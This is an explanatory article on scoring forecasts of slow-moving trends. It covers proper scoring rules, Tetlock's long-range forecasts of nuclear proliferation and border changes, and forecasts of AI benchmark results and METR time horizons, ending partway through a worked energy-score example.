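# Scoring forecasts of gradual AI trends that never resolve as discrete events

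## Why gradual change is hard to score

Forecast scoring means grading predictions against what later happened. A forecaster gives a probability for an event, or for each possible value of some number. Once the outcome is known, a formula turns the gap between forecast and outcome into a grade. Meteorologists built much of this method to check weather forecasts. Online platforms and forecasting tournaments now apply it to politics, public health and artificial intelligence (AI).

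The method suits events with dates. Many expectations about AI concern slow change instead. Compare two forecasts:

- A named model will pass a named test by 31 December.
- AI will gradually take over the work of institutions.

Anyone can grade the forecast about the model on 1 January by looking up the test result. The forecast about institutions may matter to far more people, but there will never be a date when someone can look up the answer.

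### Resolution

Before a forecast can be scored, someone must apply rules fixed in advance to decide what the true answer to the question was. Forecasters call this step resolution. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores the forecasts of thousands of people, likens these rules to a legal contract. Forecasters read them before taking part and agree to be scored by them. If two careful readers interpret a question differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the pooled forecast will mix answers to two different questions.

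Metaculus tells its question writers to avoid questions like "When will the United States collapse?" It suggests asking instead what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. That question is much easier to resolve, but it is a different question, since a country can lose points for freedom without collapsing.

Even a carefully worded question can fail. Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, for instance because news reports conflict or an expected data source has disappeared. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the rules didn't cover them, as can happen when a statistical agency changes its methods. Forecasters get no score in either case. Both problems become more likely as the horizon lengthens, and questions about slow change usually need a long horizon.

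The forecast that AI will gradually take over the work of institutions has no resolution date. Its defenders can answer every disappointing year by saying that gradual change needs more time. The forecast also has no agreed variable. The work of a tax office could mean the letters it sends, the hours its staff work or the decisions it makes. If AI drafted every letter while officials still made every decision, it would have taken over all of the work measured by letters and none of it measured by decisions. Even if everyone agreed to measure the share of decisions, there would still be no agreed threshold, since one reader might say that AI had "taken over" at 30% and another only at 95%.

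A question writer can fill these gaps by choosing a date, a variable and a threshold. One such question is "By the end of 2030, AI will decide more than half of new benefit claims in Denmark without human review, according to the national audit office." The main objection to splitting broad forecasts into narrow ones is that the narrow versions may leave out what made the original worth worrying about.

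### Three kinds of gradual claim

Some claims about gradual change are much easier to score than the one about institutions. The difficulty depends on whether the claim is about a number that someone publishes, a number that people measure in competing ways, or a concept with no accepted measure.

Forecasts of published numbers are the easiest to score. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon": the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that any model would have reached by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recalled less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that the median guess was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around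 40. Scoring this forecast only requires comparing it with METR's number, so nobody needs to argue about what counts as success.

A published estimate can still be very uncertain. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. All three of Cotra's percentiles fall within that interval. The estimate was uncertain because the test had few tasks long enough to tell strong models apart. The tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on public models, reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

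Some gradual trends are hard to score because people measure them differently. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, an essay on the website of the forecaster Nuño Sempere, gives the share of labour that AI has automated as an example. Automation often introduces a substitute for the old work and leaves that work unchanged. A restaurateur might design a new menu around what machines can cook, and portable music players gave people another way to hear music without automating concerts. It is unclear whether either should count as automated labour. The essay describes similar problems with the amount of computation that a dollar buys, though that quantity seems easier to define. Analysts can count operations at 64-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit precision, and the dollars are hard to count when a chip maker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the investor's chips. Two forecasters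 could agree on every fact and still receive different scores depending on which measure is used to resolve the question.

Published numbers can also be disputed, as a reanalysis of METR's data shows. METR treats the time that humans need for each task as known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the results without that assumption. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the time horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation. A forecast of how fast the horizon grows therefore depends much less on METR's choices than a forecast of how many hours it will reach.

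Claims are hardest to score when nobody directly measures the target concept, meaning the broad thing a forecast is about. Examples are the forecast about institutions and gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state by small steps as AI replaces them. According to an essay on Sempere's site, the forecaster Misha Yagudin knows of at least five ways to turn "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence) into a question that can resolve. The essay argues that asking several overlapping questions and summarising the answers helps, but takes more work and leaves a phrase like "disempowering humanity" very ambiguous.

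The usual remedy is an indicator, meaning a measurable quantity or checkable event taken as evidence about something broader. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, calls a question misaligned when its wording diverges from its intent. By that standard, an indicator is good enough if it carries a lot of information about what the asker cares about. Credible news reports are a good enough indicator of who won a presidential election because they nearly always agree with the official count. That justification depends on having an official count to compare with. Human influence over institutions has no equivalent, so any indicator of it has to be justified by argument.

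### Proper scoring rules

Even after a question has resolved, an obvious formula for scoring the forecast can reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with a fair die. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened, with higher scores being better, and the question is whether the next roll will be a six. An honest forecaster says 17% and can expect an average score of 0.72, while a forecaster who says 5% without believing it can expect 0.80.

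A proper scoring rule removes that incentive. It is a scoring formula under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting their real beliefs. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, state the condition for scores that work as penalties, so that lower is better. Write S(P, Q) for the average penalty that a forecaster expects when they state the forecast P but believe Q. The rule is proper if

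S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same. Some authors, and Metaculus, reverse the sign so that higher is better. All the scores below are penalties.

For yes-or-no questions the best-known proper rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability of "yes", and y is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. A perfect forecast scores 0, a permanent 50% scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. A line of algebra shows why honesty pays. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q but states p, the penalty they expect is

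q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecast, and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. For the die, a forecast of 5% now gets an average penalty of about 0.153, and the honest forecast gets about 0.139.

The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln p(y)

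Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is strictly proper, but it penalizes overconfidence far more heavily. Someone who says 99% and is wrong gets a penalty of 4.6, and someone who says 99.9% and is wrong gets 6.9. The Brier scores for these two mistakes are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. A forecaster who gave the true outcome zero probability gets an infinite logarithmic penalty.

Slow trends are usually measured as numbers, so the forecast should cover a range of values. For such forecasts, the logarithmic score replaces probability with probability density, which is the probability per unit that the forecaster assigned at the observed value. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) points out that this score gives no credit for belief in nearby values. A forecaster who expected 4.9 hours scores no better than one who expected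 40 if neither put any weight on the true value of 5.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does give credit for near misses:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gives to a value of x or less. The term 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the actual value y is x or less, and 0 otherwise. At each x, the squared bracket is therefore the Brier score for the question "will the value be x or less?", and the integral adds up these scores over every threshold. Gneiting and Raftery also note a practical advantage: the result is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, and for a forecaster who names one value with full confidence, it equals the distance between that value and y.

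### What a threshold throws away

Take a forecaster who thinks that a model's time horizon will be somewhere between 2 and 6 hours, with every value in that range equally likely. METR then publishes a figure of 5 hours. Within the range, F(x) = (x − 2)/4, and the CRPS has two parts:

- From 2 to 5 hours, the integral of ((x − 2)/4)² is 27/48, or about 0.56.
- From 5 to 6 hours, the integral of ((6 − x)/4)² is 1/48, or about 0.02.

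The total is 28/48, or about 0.58 hours. A colleague who predicted 4 hours with certainty would have scored 1. The wide forecast does better because some of its probability was near the true value.

Now suppose a tournament organiser asks a yes-or-no question instead, such as whether the time horizon will be at least 4 hours. Half of the forecaster's range lies above 4 hours, so the forecast is 50%. The Brier score is then 0.25 whatever the time horizon turns out to be.

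| Published time horizon | CRPS of the full forecast, in hours | Brier score for "at least 4 hours?" |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 hours | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 4.1 hours | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 5 hours | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 6 hours | 1.33 | 0.25 |

An outcome of 4.1 hours is close to the middle of the range the forecaster expected, and an outcome of 6 hours is at the edge. The full forecast gets a penalty four times as large for 6 hours as for 4.1. In a yes-or-no version of the question, the penalty is the same for both outcomes.

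A threshold can even put two forecasters in the wrong order. A rival who spreads belief evenly between 4 and 8 hours would answer the threshold question with 100%. If the published figure is 4.1 hours, the rival gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and beats the forecaster who said 50%. Yet the rival expected about 6 hours and was nearly 2 hours off. Scoring the full forecasts with the CRPS gives the rival 1.24 and the other forecaster, whose range was centred almost exactly on the result, 0.34. Both rules are proper, so neither forecaster had a reason to misreport their beliefs. The order is wrong because the organiser asked about only one point on the scale.

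Measurement error makes this worse. The outcomes of 3.9 and 4.1 hours in the table are practically the same, but the question resolves "no" at 3.9 and "yes" at 4.1. That 12-minute difference would change the Brier score of a forecaster who said 90% from 0.81 to 0.01. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide that noise would have partly determined how a question with a threshold anywhere from 6 to 60 hours resolved.

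Threshold questions are still useful because people find a yes-or-no question easier to answer than a request for a full distribution, and because some decisions depend on one particular level, such as a legal limit. Asking about several levels also recovers much of the information that a single level loses. In the example, questions at 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours would have revealed the rival's mistake. The CRPS extends this approach to every possible threshold.

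The CRPS also has weaknesses for slow trends. It is measured in the units of the quantity being forecast, such as hours, dollars, or percentage points, so an average across different subjects means little without rescaling. For a quantity that keeps doubling, errors in the latest period can outweigh all the earlier ones, which is a reason to score the logarithm instead. The formula above scores one value at one date, so scoring a trend's whole path takes additional tools. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so whoever picks the rule has to decide which errors matter.

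### Grading by impression

All of these scoring methods need an agreed outcome, and a claim about institutions does not supply one. Asking a well-informed person to look back and say whether the forecast was roughly right is unreliable when the forecast is vague. Luke Muehlhauser met this problem when he looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. His 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that past exercises taught him little. Many forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 held that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. A judge working from impressions has to choose a meaning after seeing what happened, and a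 generous judge and a strict one could each defend their choice. Vague statements of confidence cause the same trouble. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, US military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance". The man who wrote those words later said that he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against.

Other forecasts were precise, but the evidence needed to check them was missing. Muehlhauser warns that an agency that reliably measures something when a forecast is made may have stopped by the time the forecast falls due. Researchers in a study he commissioned ran into several versions of this problem. To check a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. For a forecast of the number of cities with more than a million people in 2000, they found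 figures for other years and had to guess. Sources on AI can disappear even faster. Papers With Code, a website where researchers tracked the best results on AI tests, shut down in July 2025, Coursera reports, though its data are still available.

The commissioned study also shows how a clear scoring rule can produce misleading results for gradual change. In 1978 a forecaster predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, and Muehlhauser considers the forecast nearly correct. But the study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. The employment rate had reached 55% by 1985, five years early and just outside the permitted margin, so the study marked the forecast wrong.

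Muehlhauser says forecasters can make almost any vague forecast precise by naming a judge in advance and predicting what that judge will decide. This can be expensive, and the forecast becomes partly a prediction about the judge's psychology. He also found that most long-range forecasting exercises gave no probabilities and no simple baseline, such as an extension of the past trend, to show whether the forecasts had been hard to make. The psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to avoiding these faults. He asked experts precise questions about the future of some 60 countries, and some of the questions looked 25 years ahead. Most of the longest forecasts had not yet come due when Muehlhauser wrote.

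## Expert forecasts of slow political change, 1988 to 2022

The last of the 25-year forecasts Tetlock had collected came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, producing what appears to be the longest scored record of forecasts about slow-moving variables. The forecasts covered the spread of nuclear weapons to new states and changes to national borders. They were a sideline to a larger project on expert political judgment, because few people expected anyone to show skill 25 years ahead.

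### The forecasters and their questions

Thirteen people forecast nuclear proliferation in 1988, and 34 people forecast both proliferation and border changes in 1997. Tetlock sorted them into specialists and generalists on each topic. In 1988, four people counted as proliferation specialists because they agreed that a good part of their career had involved studying nuclear weapon systems, nuclear strategy or proliferation. In 1997, the forecasters rated their own expertise from 1 to 5, and Tetlock asked them to choose 4 or 5 only if they had written articles or other analysis on the topic. Eleven chose 4 or 5 for proliferation, and nine did for borders. Everyone else counted as a generalist on that topic. The generalists were also highly educated, so they were harder to beat than the general public would have been.

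A country can spend decades acquiring the material, skills and equipment for a bomb, and no agreed yearly figure measures its progress. The study scores this slow process by counting the rare, discrete changes it produces. Forecasters estimated the chance that each listed country would officially declare itself a nuclear power and back the declaration with at least one verifiable test explosion. For borders, they estimated the chance that a region would break away, or that force or negotiation would move the boundary between two states. A border change counted only if at least one other state recognised it.

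Tetlock and colleagues compare the task to structural engineering. An engineer can use the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations to estimate how quickly the risk of a house sliding down a hill grows, but cannot say on which day it will slide. Forecasters likewise gave three probabilities for each country, covering the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and did not have to name a year. The probabilities were cumulative, each counting from the day of the forecast, so a longer period could never have a lower probability than a shorter one.

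If the risk is the same in every period and the periods are independent, the cumulative probability is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

where f is the chance of the event in one period and T is the number of periods. A 10% chance every five years becomes 19% over 10 years and 41% over 25. The forecasts followed this formula more closely than they followed simple addition, which would give 20% and 50%. However, most people who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than the formula requires. Proliferation specialists came closest to it.

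The answer scale was crude, running from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. Tetlock told forecasters to write zero if they thought the true figure was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zeros. Forecasters also worked fast, and most finished the proliferation questions, which required 63 separate probabilities, in about an hour.

### Beating a forecast of "no change"

The list of possible nuclear powers had 21 entries in each year. It included countries with a weapons programme, countries that had given one up, and others with the means to start one. Tetlock left out countries like Iceland and Fiji because easy cases would have lowered the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happens. Even so, only three countries on the lists became nuclear powers. India and Pakistan conducted nuclear tests in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea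 were on both lists and India only on the first, so 5 of the 42 questions with a 25-year horizon resolved "yes". Borders changed more often, in 9 of 40 cases.

When events are this rare, a forecaster can score well without knowing anything. Someone who gave every country a 0% chance of change would have been right on 37 of the 42 questions, with an average Brier score of 5/42, or 0.12. That is less than half the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. If a share b of the cases change, always forecasting "no change" scores b, and always forecasting the base rate scores b(1 − b). Only forecasts that improve on these figures show any skill at telling cases apart. The base-rate score is especially hard to beat, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the base rate in advance.

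The table gives the average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
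| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The generalists did slightly worse than the "no change" baseline on proliferation over five years, and the specialists merely matched it. Only one of the 42 questions had resolved "yes" by then, so there was almost no change to detect. Over the longer periods, both groups beat both baselines.

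The baseline also matters for simpler measures of accuracy. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023), a commentary on the study, the political scientist Paul Poast found it encouraging that forecasters had classified more than 90% of cases correctly. On proliferation, specialists gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in 96% of their forecasts, and generalists did so in 94%. But always forecasting "no change" would have been right about 92% of the time.

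### Where expertise helped

Specialists clearly did better than generalists on proliferation. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare and test a weapon, and 9% to the rest. The generalists' averages were 52% and 13%. The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the danger, since alarm makes their field look important.

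Border specialists had no such advantage over generalists. Over 25 years, they gave the borders that changed an average 37% chance of changing, slightly less than the generalists' 41%. Both groups gave the borders that stayed the same an average 14% chance of changing.

Poast suggests that proliferation is technical enough that a well-informed newspaper reader can miss important details and overestimate how easily a country can build a bomb. Border disputes require less technical knowledge. Daniel Treisman argued that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are fairly regular but not obvious. Nuclear programmes have well-defined requirements, while borders change for many different local reasons. In one example of reasoning that worked, a forecaster wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred most of them. The forecaster's exceptions were India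 and Pakistan, which were close to declaring, and North Korea, which was 5 to 10 years away. North Korea first tested a bomb nine years later.

The evidence for this advantage is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. The main statistical test compared the two groups on 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon, but every positive outcome came from India, Pakistan or North Korea. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to their commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) list the average 25-year forecasts by country. Specialists' averages were about 20 points higher than generalists' for each of these three countries, so good judgment about two regions could account for much of the result. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues also concede that experts will sometimes win by luck if researchers make enough comparisons.

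### How accuracy fell with distance

Brier scores got worse as the horizon lengthened, partly because more countries have changed after 25 years than after five. That higher base rate makes a good score harder to get, regardless of skill. The reply by Tetlock and colleagues therefore also uses the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case that changed had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

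Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the proliferation specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. Accuracy fell more on borders, from 0.86 to 0.75, and specialists had no advantage there even at five years. With only two subjects to compare, the link between faster decline and the lack of a specialist advantage could be a coincidence.

Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the Brier scores and extended them to longer horizons. The border forecasts would become no better than always forecasting 50% shortly after 50 years, while the proliferation specialists would still beat that baseline after 100. These projections are based on three horizons and assume that the world keeps changing at a similar rate. Always forecasting 50% is also a very weak baseline when change is rare.

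Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy at every horizon, and the gain was largest at 25 years. A more complex method, designed to combine the different information each person holds, did better than a plain average at 5 and 10 years, but the plain average was slightly ahead at 25. The team's explanation is that disagreement about the distant future is mostly random error, which averaging cancels out.

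### Histories that nearly happened

Because so few events decided the scores, the researchers checked how the ranking would have changed if history had gone differently. Of the alternatives they considered, Iran becoming a nuclear power came closest to happening. Specialists had given this an average probability of 52% over 25 years, and generalists 46%, so recoding Iran as a nuclear power increases the specialists' advantage. The effect size, which is the average gap between the groups divided by how much that gap varies across questions, rises from 0.40 to 0.43. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed Iran, everyone's scores would have been much worse and the effect size would have dropped to 0.36. The specialists would still have been ahead, although the team's later reply suggests that a chain reaction through the Arab world and beyond would have erased their lead. If Quebec, Scotland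 or Kurdistan had become independent, neither group would have been clearly ahead on the border questions.

In a separate question in 1997, Tetlock asked proliferation specialists and generalists how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists put the chance at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while generalists said 13% and 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, the generalists would have scored better, with an average Brier score across the two horizons of 0.73, against 0.85 for the specialists.

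The researchers point out that this follows from logic alone, because forecasters who gave a disaster a lower probability lose more when it happens. They therefore recommend the harsher logarithmic score for catastrophes. In their own data, however, the coarse scale had produced so many zeros that they replaced each with 1% before computing logarithmic scores. This capped the penalty at 4.6, even for someone who had called an event virtually impossible.

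Poast questions whether forecasts should be scored on yes-or-no outcomes, since a good theory's predictions depend on certain conditions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war and instability, on the assumption that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead. Many people consider the prediction a failure, and anyone scoring only the outcome would count it as wrong even if the reasoning was sound.

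### What a count of tests leaves out

The scoring rule counts proliferation only when a state publicly declares that it has a weapon and backs the declaration with a test. A state can get very close to a weapon, or even build an arsenal, without being counted.

South Africa was on the list. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types*, the country had six finished nuclear weapons when President de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990. The Independent reported in 1993 that de Klerk had told parliament about the weapons and said South Africa had never tested them. Within five years of the first forecasts, the country had possessed a small arsenal and dismantled it. Under the study's rule, this counted as no change, so a forecaster who gave South Africa a zero got a perfect score.

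Israel was also on the 1988 list, and its question was whether it would openly admit to having nuclear weapons. According to the study, Israel had detonated a bomb in 1967. But Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, writes that Israel has apparently never tested one, although it has probably had usable weapons since 1973 and perhaps since 1967. Because the question was about open admission, a forecaster could be certain that the arsenal existed and still correctly answer zero.

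Even for the countries that did test, the count can give a misleading date. According to *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and decided to manufacture weapons in the late 1980s or early 1990s. Tetlock and colleagues recorded the change in 1998, so anyone who said in 1988 that India would build weapons within five years may have been right and still lost points. When they checked this case by treating India as a declared power from the start, the two groups' five-year scores stayed the same to two decimal places. The ranking was therefore robust to how India was classified, but the check does not recover the years of change that the rule missed.

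The study counted North Korea's 2006 nuclear test as a "yes", which settled the 10-year question asked in 1997. But the test released less than a kiloton of energy, and Hymans argues that this failure showed North Korea was not yet a nuclear weapon state.

Iran is the clearest example of how much can change while the count stays the same. Levite and Dalton define a threshold state as one that could acquire a nuclear explosive within roughly three to six months of deciding to. By 2022 many observers thought Iran was on the verge of becoming a nuclear power, but the scoring rule put it in the same category as Sweden. A forecaster who gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power, the specialists' average, received a penalty of 0.27, while one who gave it no chance received none.

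Counting an earlier step in the process would catch more of this movement but introduce other errors. The usual choice is a "significant quantity" of fissile material, roughly enough for one bomb, which the International Atomic Energy Agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Hymans describes how this measure failed in North Korea. From the early 1990s, US intelligence judged that the country probably had one or two bombs because it believed that North Korea had extracted enough plutonium. Documents that North Korea provided in 2008 indicated that it had removed no plutonium from the reactor before 1992. Stockpiles are easy to hide, and political pressure can influence estimates of them. A successful test is public and hard to dispute, and Hymans argues that it also marks a real change, because acquiring even a small arsenal transforms a country's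 international position. He would therefore keep the test as the main indicator and also study why some states might not conduct one.

Fissile material is also only one part of a weapon. Levite and Dalton list four other things a state needs: a working warhead design, a way to deliver the warhead, armed forces prepared to use it, and a political strategy for holding the option open. They warn that well-informed observers acting in good faith can weigh these differently and reach different conclusions about how close a state is. Anyone scoring a country's distance from a bomb would first have to decide whose estimate to use.

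## Forecasts of AI benchmark scores and task length

An AI benchmark is a set of test problems, and developers regularly publish how well new models do on them. Forecasts of these results are easier to score than forecasts of a country's progress towards a nuclear bomb, because nobody has to wait for a rare event. But the result used to score a forecast may be out of date, incomplete or later revised.

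### A survey of forecasts for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It reached the 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. The research group Epoch AI later analysed the results. Most respondents were fairly new to AI. They leaned towards expecting fast progress, and half thought machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

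| Question | Starting value given | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
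| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench. The FrontierMath result overstates the forecasters' accuracy because it combines two groups that erred in opposite directions. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 24% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The pooled median was 40%.

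On Cybench, some respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend, and others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. Respondents also started from too low a figure, because AI Digest had told them that the best score so far was 35% when a US government institute had already measured 45%, as AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) acknowledges.

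The largest miss was on revenue, where the outcome was 1.9 times the median forecast. Again, the starting value was out of date. The $4.7 billion given to respondents used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. If respondents multiplied the number they were given by an expected growth rate, the old figure accounts for roughly half of the miss on a logarithmic scale. Cotra, who placed third in the survey, concluded that she must have made her forecast of about $17 billion this way. The rest of the miss came from underestimating growth. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold.

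Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 111 and 149 people did so on each question. Across the seven questions, these intervals contained the outcome 77% of the time on average, close to the intended 80%. This average is weaker evidence than the number of intervals suggests, because misses on the same question are correlated. Everyone who answered the revenue question, for example, faced the same surprising year, so their misses count for little more than one piece of evidence.

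### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon puts tasks of very different lengths on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on every task six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

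P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes through 80%.

The ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons depends on b. For a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the 80% horizon is 2.5 hours if b is 1 and 5 hours if b is 2. Neither horizon measures how long a model can work unattended. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon of two hours does not mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

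In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel for the longest 80% horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This already exceeded the public's median, and the record had to grow only another 10% in almost eight months to reach the experts' median.

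In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's results for public models. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news article on the update, that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate for these tasks, so the figure cannot answer the panel's question about the 80% horizon and can be compared only loosely with Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon at 50% success. The record in January was 4 hours 49 minutes. By March, Cotra considered that forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it. A working week of about 40 hours lies between the two guesses, but METR's new tasks may not measure the same thing as the old ones.

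### Scoring a whole path

Each of these forecasts is for one date, but a gradual trend has a value at every date. The simplest way to score a forecast of the whole path is to average the CRPS, the score for a full distribution introduced earlier, across dates. The errors below are in doublings, so predicting 8 hours when the answer is 16 is the same size of error as predicting 16 when the answer is 32.

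An average over many dates can look like much more evidence than it is. A record set in May still stands in June unless another model beats it, and someone who misjudges the growth rate will be wrong in the same direction month after month. If every pair of errors has correlation r, then n dates tell us as much about a forecaster's average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent dates would. With 12 monthly readings and a correlation of 0.9, that is 1.1 independent dates. A year of monthly scores for one trend is therefore little better than a single score.

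The average CRPS also ignores whether the forecasts for different dates fit together. The expert panel's median forecast for the 80% horizon was 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would reach 8 hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours in four years takes 1.2 doublings, or one every 39 months, yet the record had just doubled within three weeks of the survey's opening. The two medians need not describe any one expert's expectations, but anyone who gave both answers was predicting an abrupt slowdown.

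A score for joint distributions, which give probabilities to whole paths, takes these connections into account. One such score is the energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery describe as a generalisation of the CRPS:

ES(P, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the path that occurred, X and X′ are two paths drawn independently from the forecast P, and E means the average over these draws. The distance ‖X − y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps at each date. The first term penalises forecasts that are far from what happened. The second corrects for how spread out the forecast is, so that forecasters have no reason to exaggerate or hide their uncertainty. With only one date, the formula gives the CRPS.

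Suppose two forecasters both expect a time horizon of around 8 hours in June and 32 hours in December. Each gives a 50% chance that the June value will be one doubling higher, at 16 hours, and a 50% chance that it will be one doubling lower, at 4 hours. For December, they give the same odds to 64 and 16 hours. They disagree only about how the two values are related. The first thinks that if June is above or below the expected value, December will be too, and so gives a 50% chance each to 16 then 64 hours and 4 then 16 hours. The second thinks the two values are independent and gives each of the four combinations a 25% chance.

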